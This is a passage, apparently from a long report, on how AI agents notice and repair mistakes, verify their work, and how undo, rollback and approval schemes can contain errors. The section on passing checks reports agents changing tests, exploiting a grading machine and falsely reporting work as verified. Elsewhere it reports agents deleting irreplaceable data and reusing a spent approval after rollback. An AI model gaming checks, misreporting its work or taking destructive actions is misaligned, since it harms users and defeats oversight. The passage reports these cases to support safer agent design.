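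The shop can look for such payments by asking the model 20 times about each of a few hundred payments from past months, including the awkward ones. If the answers vary but the correct one is clearly ahead, voting should work. If the same wrong answer is consistently the most common, the shop has to either change the model's input, for instance by having code convert every date to one format, or send those payments to a person.

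## Do agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

Even an agent with good tools and well-chosen decisions will sometimes make a mistake, such as refunding a toaster on order 4390 instead of the kettle on order 4417. The harm depends on what the agent does next. A full recovery has four stages, and the agent can fail at any of them.

| Stage | A good outcome | A bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the error exists | The payment tool replies, "Refunded one toaster, $52" | The tool replies, "OK" |
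| The agent notices | It sees that the customer complained about a kettle | It takes the reply as a success and moves on |
| It repairs the damage | It cancels the payment and corrects order 4390 | It apologises but leaves the payment in place |
| It finishes the task | It refunds the kettle and tells the customer what happened | It stops after cancelling the payment |

If an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each stage it reaches, it recovers fully from only 41% of its mistakes. A test that records only whether the task succeeded can't show which stage failed, but several recent studies have looked at the stages separately.

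### Evidence that agents ignore

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The errors typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the contradiction.

In 41 of the 60 cases, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

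Noticing a problem rarely led to a repair. Errors were flagged in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the faulty state. In a typical case, an agent stuck in a loop chose a different next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that used the evidence and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded, so its run would not be in the sample. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and no person has checked a sample of its records. The runs come from older systems, and most involved answering research questions. In about 16 of the 95, the model provider's content filter stopped the run and the harness printed a final answer that no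 agent had written, so those agents may have lost a chance to correct themselves.

### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that included successful runs. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs. Agents that made a mistake still completed the task 30.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs, they never noticed the mistake.

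Agents fixing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. On a set of command-line tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback from the environment, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems that the agents fixing software had missed. That is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from feedback.

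When there was no error message or other visible sign of trouble, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. Mistakes also came in clusters. The next step was wrong 3% to 5% of the time after a correct step and 40% to 58% of the time after a wrong one. Part of this gap arises because a step that builds on an error usually counts as an error too.

### What a clean check is worth

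Agents rarely skip checking their work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the environment as it was then, and ran the official tests. This let them compare the agent's own assessment of its solution with the test results.

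The agents checked their first solution 99.5% of the time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When they found a problem, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when they found none, it was right only 52% of the time.

A clean check means so little here because most first solutions were wrong. The study's averages correspond roughly to the following picture.

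| Of 100 first solutions | Agent's check finds an error | Agent's check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| About 31 are right | 3 | 28 |
| About 69 are wrong | 42 | 27 |

Of the 55 solutions that pass, 27 are wrong. If 90 of the 100 had been right to begin with, the same checks would have passed about 81 right solutions and 4 wrong ones, so about 95% of the passing solutions would have been right. A shop therefore can't judge its agent's report of "checked, no problems" without knowing how often the agent gets that kind of refund right before checking.

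The work after the first solution still raised the average success rate by 25 percentage points, and the agents best at repairing detected errors also had the highest final scores.

### Inheriting a mistake

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) compared how different agents handled the same mistakes, whereas the studies above compare agents that made different ones. They collected 129 errors that agents had made naturally while serving simulated telecom and banking customers, handling scripted requests, or using AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. For each one, they restored the environment to the moment just after the error and had another agent continue.

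Twelve models faced these errors with four levels of help. Ten of the models ran on all 129 errors and two OpenAI models ran on 75, for a total of 5,760 continuations. At the first level, the agent received no help. At the second, it received a notice that an earlier action was a mistake. At the third, the notice also identified the action, and at the fourth, it explained what the action had changed and gave guidance on repairing it.

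| Help | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| Notice of a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| Location of the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best, but it recovered completely from only 16% of errors without help and 27% with repair guidance. Knowing which action was wrong hardly helped most models, and the results were similar in Ray and Goyal's text adventure games. An alert that reads "step 4 was wrong" may therefore do little to help the refund agent. A better alert would explain that step 4 refunded a toaster, that the payment can be cancelled until 3 p.m., and that the customer still needs $38.

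### What counts as a recovery

These rates are low partly because *SecondChance* defines recovery strictly. By the end of the run, the agent must have corrected the error, left protected data intact and passed the original task's test. In tasks with a simulated customer, the agent must also meet the customer's goal, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error, either before or after fixing it.

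An agent can correct an error and still fail to complete the task. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors in the telecom and banking tasks but never completed the customer's request. Agents can also pass a task's test without correcting their original error, which happened in 40 of the 84 successful AppWorld runs. Some of those runs left a duplicate payment in place, so a shop that counted them as successes would lose money without knowing it.

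Some of the errors may have been impossible to fix. Before testing any models, Dokme and colleagues looked for a fix to each error and carried out a working one for 57. They proved from the environment's code that 15 could not be fixed, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be. In one of the 15, a user asked an agent to add a company to a watchlist, and the agent placed an order for a share instead. This error counted as impossible to fix because the system could cancel the order but not delete it from the records. That standard is strict, since a real customer might well accept a cancelled order.

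Among errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from about a third without help and 54% with guidance. These rates are much higher than the headline rates, but 54% is still poor for an agent that has received instructions for the repair. Of the 57 fixable errors, 12 were not corrected by any model.

Repairs didn't always last, either. On the scripted requests, 13 of the 84 guided runs that corrected the error later undid the correction. A harness that checks a repair only once, right after the agent makes it, would miss these reversals.

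*SecondChance* measures recovery from a selected set of errors, most of which came from a model other than the one being tested. Many of its twelve models are fairly small, and GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort, so the best current agents may do better. In a separate set of runs on fixable telecom errors, with 54 per model, GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error without help in 27 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 still passed the original task's test in 36 of its runs.

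### Asking a model to reconsider

The simplest way to catch mistakes is to ask the model to check its answer. Early papers reported large gains from this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests with and without using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. They found that some of the gains depended on using those answers.

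| Accuracy | First answer | After reconsidering twice | With correct answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models couldn't reliably tell which of their answers were wrong, so they changed right answers as well. To see when reconsidering pays off, let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that the model spoils, and g the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The new accuracy is

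a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

Self-correction raises an agent's accuracy, a, only if (1 − a)g is greater than ah, where g is the share of wrong answers it fixes and h is the share of right answers it spoils. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, g must be more than 19 times h. If that agent spoils 1% of its right answers, it must fix more than 19% of its wrong ones to improve. External feedback lowers h by identifying which answers are already right. With perfect feedback, h is zero and any repair raises accuracy.

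Newer models are better at correcting themselves than the long-outdated ones Huang and colleagues tested. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models without external feedback and found average gains in every set of tasks. The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model has to make a long formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on them and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones.

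On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Models gained more from reconsidering on the kinds of question where answers were easier to verify. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reconsidering with using the same computation to generate new answers and take a vote among them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, voting did better than having copies of the model debate each other.

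The refund agent can therefore usefully recheck anything it can verify from its context, such as whether three refunds add up to the right total, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether the card payment went through.

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compared results on arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. External or stronger feedback improved every result it listed, while asking a model to reconsider its answer without such feedback had mixed effects and often made results worse. This difference may persist as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the remaining ones lie deeper in their reasoning, where reconsidering is least likely to catch them.

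### Repair, restart or leave alone?

After a failed attempt, a harness can show the agent its mistake or discard the attempt and start again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that starting again worked better for small models writing code on the same budget. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) found that a model writing programs to control robots succeeded 45 percentage points less often when it reflected on a failure and repaired its program than when it generated a new one. This may be because the failed attempt stays in the context, as in *Feedback That Backfires*.

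Feedback can still help if it adds new information. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested different kinds of feedback on small code models. Showing a model its failing program again gave it no new information, while facts from running the program, such as which requirement it had violated, were associated with recovery. *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, which also compared feedback with starting again, found no clear advantage for such facts over generic messages, so the question remains open for small models. Starting again also can't reverse some actions an agent has already taken, such as making a payment.

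Interrupting an agent that is doing well can make it fail. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,864 runs and tried adding advice at each step except the last, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. In AppWorld runs that would have succeeded without advice, adding it at a random step lowered success by up to 14 percentage points for one model and 32 for the other.

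The models' uncertainty indicated to some extent which runs were failing, but it was poor at predicting the step where advice would help. Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured effects of advice and limited how often it could interrupt successful runs. The monitor raised scores by 7.8 points on average. A shop without such a monitor would do better to interrupt its agent only for a definite error, such as a payment that doesn't match the order.

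### Building feedback for agents

Anthropic's C compiler project is a detailed example of feedback designed for agents. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of Linux. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

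The agents worked without supervision, so Carlini put most of the effort into their tests and environment. The agents could run large collections of existing compiler tests, and Carlini added new tests after seeing what went wrong. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini set up automatic checks that kept such changes out of the shared code.

The test output also had to suit a model. Thousands of lines of results would have filled the model's context, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Each error appeared on one line with the word "ERROR" and its cause, so that an agent could find it by searching. Agents also tended to run tests for hours because they can't tell how much time has passed, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when a change had broken something. The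 samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

Building Linux was one enormous task with a single result, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. To fix this, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a trusted reference. The harness compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by moving some of them back to GCC. If one file in 1,000 were faulty, halving the group each time would find it in about ten builds.

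The same method can be used in accounting. If the agent's reconciliation for a month is off by $38, and an accountant has already matched that month's payments correctly, the harness can replace half of the agent's matches with the accountant's and check whether the difference disappears. This is only useful for testing the agent on past months, since a shop that already had correct matches for the current month wouldn't need the agent's.

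Carlini reports no results for the same agents without these aids, so we can't tell how much each aid contributed. The model mattered too, because earlier versions of Opus had failed to produce a compiler that could build large projects.

Software also gives agents unusually good feedback, but even this feedback often doesn't help. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that much of the output agents get from running code gives no clue about where the bug is. For example, some commands fail because a software package is missing, and others report only that all tests passed.

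### Passing the check without doing the job

The main objection to relying on feedback is that an agent may pass a check without achieving the check's purpose. Carlini warns that unless the tests are nearly perfect, the agent will solve the wrong problem. The compiler is a mild example. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a small piece of code in an old 16-bit format, and the agents couldn't make theirs small enough, so their compiler calls GCC for that part. Linux starts, but the compiler is not quite as independent as Carlini asked.

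*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other ways in which coding agents can pass tests without doing the work. They can look up the original fix, find it in leftover project history, change the tests, or write code that handles only the cases they can see. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents sometimes got a system running again just long enough to pass the check. In an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own commands on the grading machine.

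A run can also pass its test and do serious damage elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest folder it found, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, three-quarters of them irreversible. Such actions were rare, and a keyword search missed 77% of them.

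Retrying makes a check's flaws matter more, especially on hard tasks. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing the check, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. About 3% of the accepted work will be wrong. If the task is so hard that only 1% of attempts are right, half of the accepted work will be wrong, even though the check passes wrong work no more often than before.

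*To Run or Not to Run* found that passing an agent's own tests is not a reliable sign of a correct fix. One remedy is to have someone else write the tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one agent to write tests and another to repair code. Feedback from the generated tests raised the repair agent's success rate from 68.3% to 72.6%. Using the benchmark's official tests instead raised it to 77.6%, so the generated tests provided a little under half the gain of the official ones.

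Another remedy is to review the whole trajectory, which is difficult even for leading models. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake in long runs, and none succeeded in more than a third of the runs. A small model the researchers trained for this task did better. When it chose the best of several runs, success on command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A shop can choose among several runs only where the extra attempts do no harm, for instance in a copy of its database.

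Designers can also keep the answers and the grading system where the agent can't read or change them, and test for the result they want. The refund agent can set an order's status to "refunded" without sending any money, so a check that reads only the status can pass when the customer hasn't been paid. A better check would use the payment service's records to confirm that $38 went to the right card and nothing was refunded for the toaster, and would run again a few days later in case the payment bounced.

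## What makes an agent's actions reversible?

When a shop's agent refunds the wrong order, it changes the order's status, sends a payment and emails the customer. Staff can reset the status in seconds and may be able to stop the payment, but they can't unsend the email. Agents rarely repair such mistakes completely, even with guidance, so the shop has good reason to design the environment with ways to undo them.

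### What an exact undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for putting things back exactly as they were:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the complete earlier state.
- The agent, or whoever is undoing the action, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

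A log can meet the first requirement without meeting the others. It may show that order 4390 used to be "delivered", but an agent can't restore that status if its tool can only move orders forward. The one-way statuses that make an agent's next step obvious therefore also make its mistakes harder to undo. And if the customer has already seen "refunded" on the shop's website and bought a replacement, resetting the status doesn't undo that purchase.

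### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The last column applies the classes to the refund agent.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Suggested rule | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved state | Act, then notify someone | Changing an order's status, if all three requirements hold |
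| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Making a payment that the shop can reverse for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Making a payment that only the recipient can return |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without permission | Emailing the customer |

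The class of a payment depends on the payment service and on how much time has passed. Emails are in R4 because deleting a message doesn't remove what its reader has learned. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme but counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. That seems right for an email that gives the wrong refund date, but not for one that reveals another customer's address.

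Reversibility is also different from harm. Most emails to customers are irreversible and harmless, while a wrong charge can leave someone short of rent money even if the shop refunds it a week later.

A tool belongs in the class of its least reversible effect. A single tool that updated the order, paid the customer and sent the email would be in R4, while three separate tools would let the shop treat each action differently. Anthropic's advice about merging tools concerns lookups, and this is a reason not to extend it to actions.

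Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft ratings for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. They rated 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class and 31 in the restorable class.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Sufi agreed with the draft on only 75 of these, rating 67 as less reversible and 6 as more reversible. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools that the draft had classed as restorable in that class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. Sufi is a coauthor and worked with AI suggestions, so the review wasn't independent, but the result suggests that it is easy to overestimate how much an agent can undo.

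Zhai and colleagues argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action, not the agent, since a better planner can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means that a team has to change its tools to make actions easier to undo. It can save checkpoints, group changes into transactions, prepare compensating actions, or hold actions that affect outside systems until it has checked them.

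### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state, and rollback means returning to it. An agent's mistake can affect both its files and its context, so *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores the two together.

1. Each time the model chooses an action, the system saves the context and records the state of the agent's files.
2. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it calls a tool that lists earlier checkpoints and what happened after each one.
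3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what failed and what to try instead.
4. The system restores the files and the context to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

The system keeps its copies of the files outside the folder where the agent works. This is sensible because an agent that can delete a live database, as Replit's did, might also delete a backup stored beside it.

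Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in order. After each failed submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met. A run ended in failure when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The researchers compared rewinding with continuing from the current state, restarting with a record of earlier failures, and continuing while a small model checked every action and blocked those it classified as unsafe.

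| Tasks completed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restarting | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continuing with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's advantage over restarting in success rate was not statistically significant. The poor result for safety review comes from one small reviewer, and the system also blocked an action whenever the reviewer failed or gave an unreadable reply. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, the gain was smaller. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting.

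One task shows why restarting can be worse than rewinding. The agent had to repair an astronomy software library and then generate a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. The repairs went well at first under all three approaches. The agent that continued without restarting or rewinding ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files, and it could not recreate them exactly. Each restart brought back the original files but erased the repairs, and the restarting agent failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent also used the wrong setting, but it returned to the moment just before that mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

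Restoring only part of the state can be worse than not rewinding. When the system restored GPT-5.4's context but not its files, success fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for continuing without rewinding. The agent was then working from a context that no longer matched the files. Without the note, success was 51.2%, probably because agents had no record of the failed attempt and repeated it.

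Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found a similar but smaller effect in simulated science experiments. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 69.4% of the time with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. In their system, an agent can request a rollback, but a separate model call decides whether to allow it. If the request is approved, the system looks for the latest checkpoint before the obstacle appeared, to keep as much good work as possible. With an older method that rolled back about three times per task, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% with no recovery method, so frequent rollback can do harm.

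Both systems were tested in favourable conditions. AgentRewind relied on a checking program to detect mistakes, and the refund agent often has no such program. AgentRewind also restores only files, so a rewind would bring back a deleted receipt template but would not reverse the $52 payment.

### Making all the changes or none

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend this to everything an agent does during a task. Their system, Cordon, handles a task in three stages:

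1. While the agent works, its file changes go into a private copy, which it can read as if the changes were real. Payments, messages and other outward actions go into a queue.
2. Cordon checks the changes and the queue together, including which earlier results each of them came from.
3. If everything passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the queue. Otherwise, it discards both.

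Checking the whole task can reveal problems that are invisible in any single step. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret access key, summarise the log and post the summary to a staff channel. All three actions are normal, but together they could leak the key.

In 45 workflows with risks of this kind, an unprotected agent took the harmful action every time. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while simpler safeguards modelled on existing ones stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so we can't infer from this result how many harmful actions it would catch in ordinary work. On small sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

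Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon's rollback with Git, the program most developers use to save versions of code. They ran five scripted failures three times each, undid them, and tested whether the work could continue.

| Method | Typical number of differences left | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

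Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Adding the clean command removed them, but it didn't restore changed file permissions, which caused the remaining three failures.

A private copy is less useful when an agent has to see how the real system responds, for instance to check whether its repair to an online service worked. STRATUS, a 2025 system in which several agents repair faults in cloud services, therefore works on the real system and prepares to undo each change. As Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR*, it divides a repair into short transactions, saves a checkpoint for each one and records its actions. STRATUS uses a single measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep a transaction. If the fault has got worse, an undo agent reverses the actions, and STRATUS can try another repair from the earlier state.

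*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends this kind of safety rule because it makes rollback possible. But the rule protects only what it measures. For example, if it counts failed customer requests, a repair that stops the failures by deleting a backlog of unpaid orders would look like an improvement.

### Offsetting an action that the shop can't erase

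Some jobs take hours and involve several companies, so one database can't treat them as a single transaction. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job into small transactions and pairing each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. They called this a saga. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that if a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order.

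Suppose the agent sends the customer a replacement kettle and charges for fast delivery.

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Reserve a kettle | Release the kettle |
| Charge $6 for delivery | Refund $6 |
| Book a courier | Cancel the booking and pay a $2 fee |

If no courier is available, the system refunds the $6 and then releases the kettle. If the customer cancels after the booking, the system cancels the courier first, and the shop loses $2. Either way, the customer's card statement may show both a charge and a refund, so the result is acceptable but not the same as if nothing had happened.

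Wang and colleagues point out that compensation can also fail. If the $6 refund doesn't go through, the harness has to record the failure and either try again or tell a member of staff. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensation is harder when several agents are working at once. For example, one agent might add a returned kettle to the stock by mistake, and another might sell it before the first agent's compensation removes it, so the shop would owe a customer a kettle it doesn't have.

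The system also has to decide how much to compensate. Zhai and colleagues studied this problem in tasks where the user changes their mind partway through. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and goes back to just before it, keeping the earlier work. If a customer asks for a replacement after the agent has sent a refund, the agent would reverse the payment but keep the order details it had looked up. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this method did about as well as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

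Employees who press an undo button need to know what it can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a screen that previews which steps the system will restore and marks the effects it can't reverse automatically. For a toaster order, the screen could list the order status as "will be restored", the payment as "will be cancelled, $2 fee" and the email as "already sent".

### Holding outward actions

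Of these mechanisms, only the queue in Cordon, which Chen and colleagues call an outbox, can fully undo an email, because it acts before anyone receives the message. Cancelling a queued payment also meets all three requirements for exact restoration, because the shop knows what was there before, can remove the payment itself, and has not yet sent anything outside. Holding a payment for an hour therefore makes it restorable only during that hour, after which it might be hard to recover.

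The delay makes the customer wait, and the agent can't learn whether the payment succeeded until it is released. If the card has expired, the payment will fail only then, perhaps after the agent has finished. The payment tool should therefore return "queued until 3:00 p.m., not yet sent" instead of "OK". The harness should hold the agent's email to the customer until the payment succeeds, because otherwise the customer may be told about a refund that never arrives.

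The system also has to track what it has already sent. If Cordon crashes while releasing the queue, it leaves pending actions pending and doesn't resend an action marked as sent without evidence that the first attempt failed. It records uncertain cases for someone to examine, because a wrong guess could mean paying a customer twice.

### When an undo causes new damage

Restoring an old version of a file erases every later change to it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. An agent edited each file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four files.

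| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Exact restoration | Colleague's work lost | Colleague's work lost |
| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Exact restoration | No change to the file | No change to the file |
| Merge the versions | Exact restoration | Only the agent's edit removed | No change to the file |

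A test that only compares the result with the starting state can miss this damage. In one database experiment, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the colleague's row. The shop's undo tool could avoid a similar problem by changing an order back to "delivered" only if the order still has the status the agent set. If someone on staff has changed the status since, the tool should leave it alone and report the conflict.

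Rollback can also lead an agent to repeat a payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 and then crashes. The harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment, so it has no memory of paying and pays again. Payment services usually catch duplicates by checking the unique reference on each request, but the restored model makes up a new reference, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a simulated bank and never in 10 trials without a restore.

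Single-use approvals have the same weakness. An agent restored to a point just after a manager's approval still has that approval in its context and may use it again. In the experiment, reusing the approval worked both times when the server checked only that it was genuine, and never when the server kept a record of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover actions for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

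They propose logging every irreversible action and having a model compare new requests with the log after a restore. They have not yet built this, and the model could make mistakes. A simpler option for the refund agent is to have the payment tool calculate the reference from the order number and the item, so that a second request for the same kettle carries the same reference. A limit on total refunds, enforced by the payment service, would also reject the second $38 refund.

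Even a perfect restoration doesn't correct the reasoning that led to the mistake. If the agent refunded the toaster because it misread the policy on damaged goods, it can misread the policy again after a rollback. A note about the failure helps only if it identifies the cause correctly. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent can draw too broad a lesson from one failure and rule out methods that would have worked. For instance, after one expired card, it might write that card refunds don't work and start giving everyone store credit.

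A mistaken belief can also survive in notes that an agent keeps from one task to the next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory in *Always-On Agents*, and found that researchers pay more attention to storing and retrieving what an agent remembers than to controlling, restoring or deleting it. If the refund agent has saved "this customer's toaster was faulty", the shop needs to delete that note as well as reverse the payment.

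### Asking for approval or relying on undo

People stop paying attention when an agent asks them to approve too many actions, so requiring approval for each action may not be safer than fixing mistakes afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

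A test described by the developer blog Hyrax provides stronger evidence. People reviewing an agent's commands blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent that uses the classifier, but we would expect reviewers to catch fewer dangerous commands as they tire.

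The time that each approach takes depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Let a be the time needed to approve one action, e the share of actions that are wrong, d the share of errors that a later check catches, and u the time needed to undo one error. Undo takes less staff time than approval if

e × d × u < a

Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds a year and 1% of them are wrong. If staff take 30 seconds to approve each refund, they spend 83 hours a year. Suppose instead that an automatic check during the one-hour hold catches 90% of the errors and rarely stops a correct refund. If staff take five minutes to undo each error it catches, they spend 7.5 hours. Approval would take less time only if more than 11% of refunds were wrong. The check would miss 10 wrong refunds, worth $380 at an average of $38. If staff approving refunds caught errors at the same rate as the reviewers in the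 test, they would miss 86, worth about $3,300.

Approvals also slow the agent down. In the risky workflows Chen and colleagues tested, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and got it. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks were faster with Cordon than without it. The rollback typically took about 4 milliseconds.

Labelling actions by reversibility doesn't by itself reduce the number of requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of agents doing ordinary work. In 456 retail conversations, the rules would have produced 776 requests, exactly as many as asking before every change. Saving copies of private files first removed only one request across all 1,209 ordinary runs, because it applied to almost none of the actions. To save staff time, a shop would have to make its agent's frequent actions reversible.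 For a refund agent, these are payments and order changes.

Preferring reversible actions is an older idea. Waghmare and Sufi cite work from 2017 on reset policies, which learn to return a robot or other agent to its starting state and can stop it from entering states it can't reliably leave. Other researchers penalized agents during training for side effects that made previously reachable states unreachable.

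Blocking every action without a known undo is too strict for many jobs. A shop, for example, has to send money and emails that it can't take back. Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, applies this rule to agents serving simulated customers. It raised average scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. Four of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's average score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may have stopped some harmful errors that the scores don't reflect.

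A more practical policy is to make common actions reversible and save approval requests for unusual ones that are both harmful and hard to undo, such as a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order. People may also read plans more carefully than individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. For an unusual refund, the shop could therefore show a manager the order, amount, card and draft email together, and ask for one decision before issuing the refund or sending the email.

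## Do stronger models still need carefully built environments?

Spending limits, checkpoints and undo tools take work to build, and developers release better models every few months, so a shop could reasonably ask whether to wait for a model that doesn't need them. Some parts of a harness lose their value as models improve, but experiments that run several models in several harnesses suggest that it is hard to predict which parts, and for which models.

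### The case for waiting

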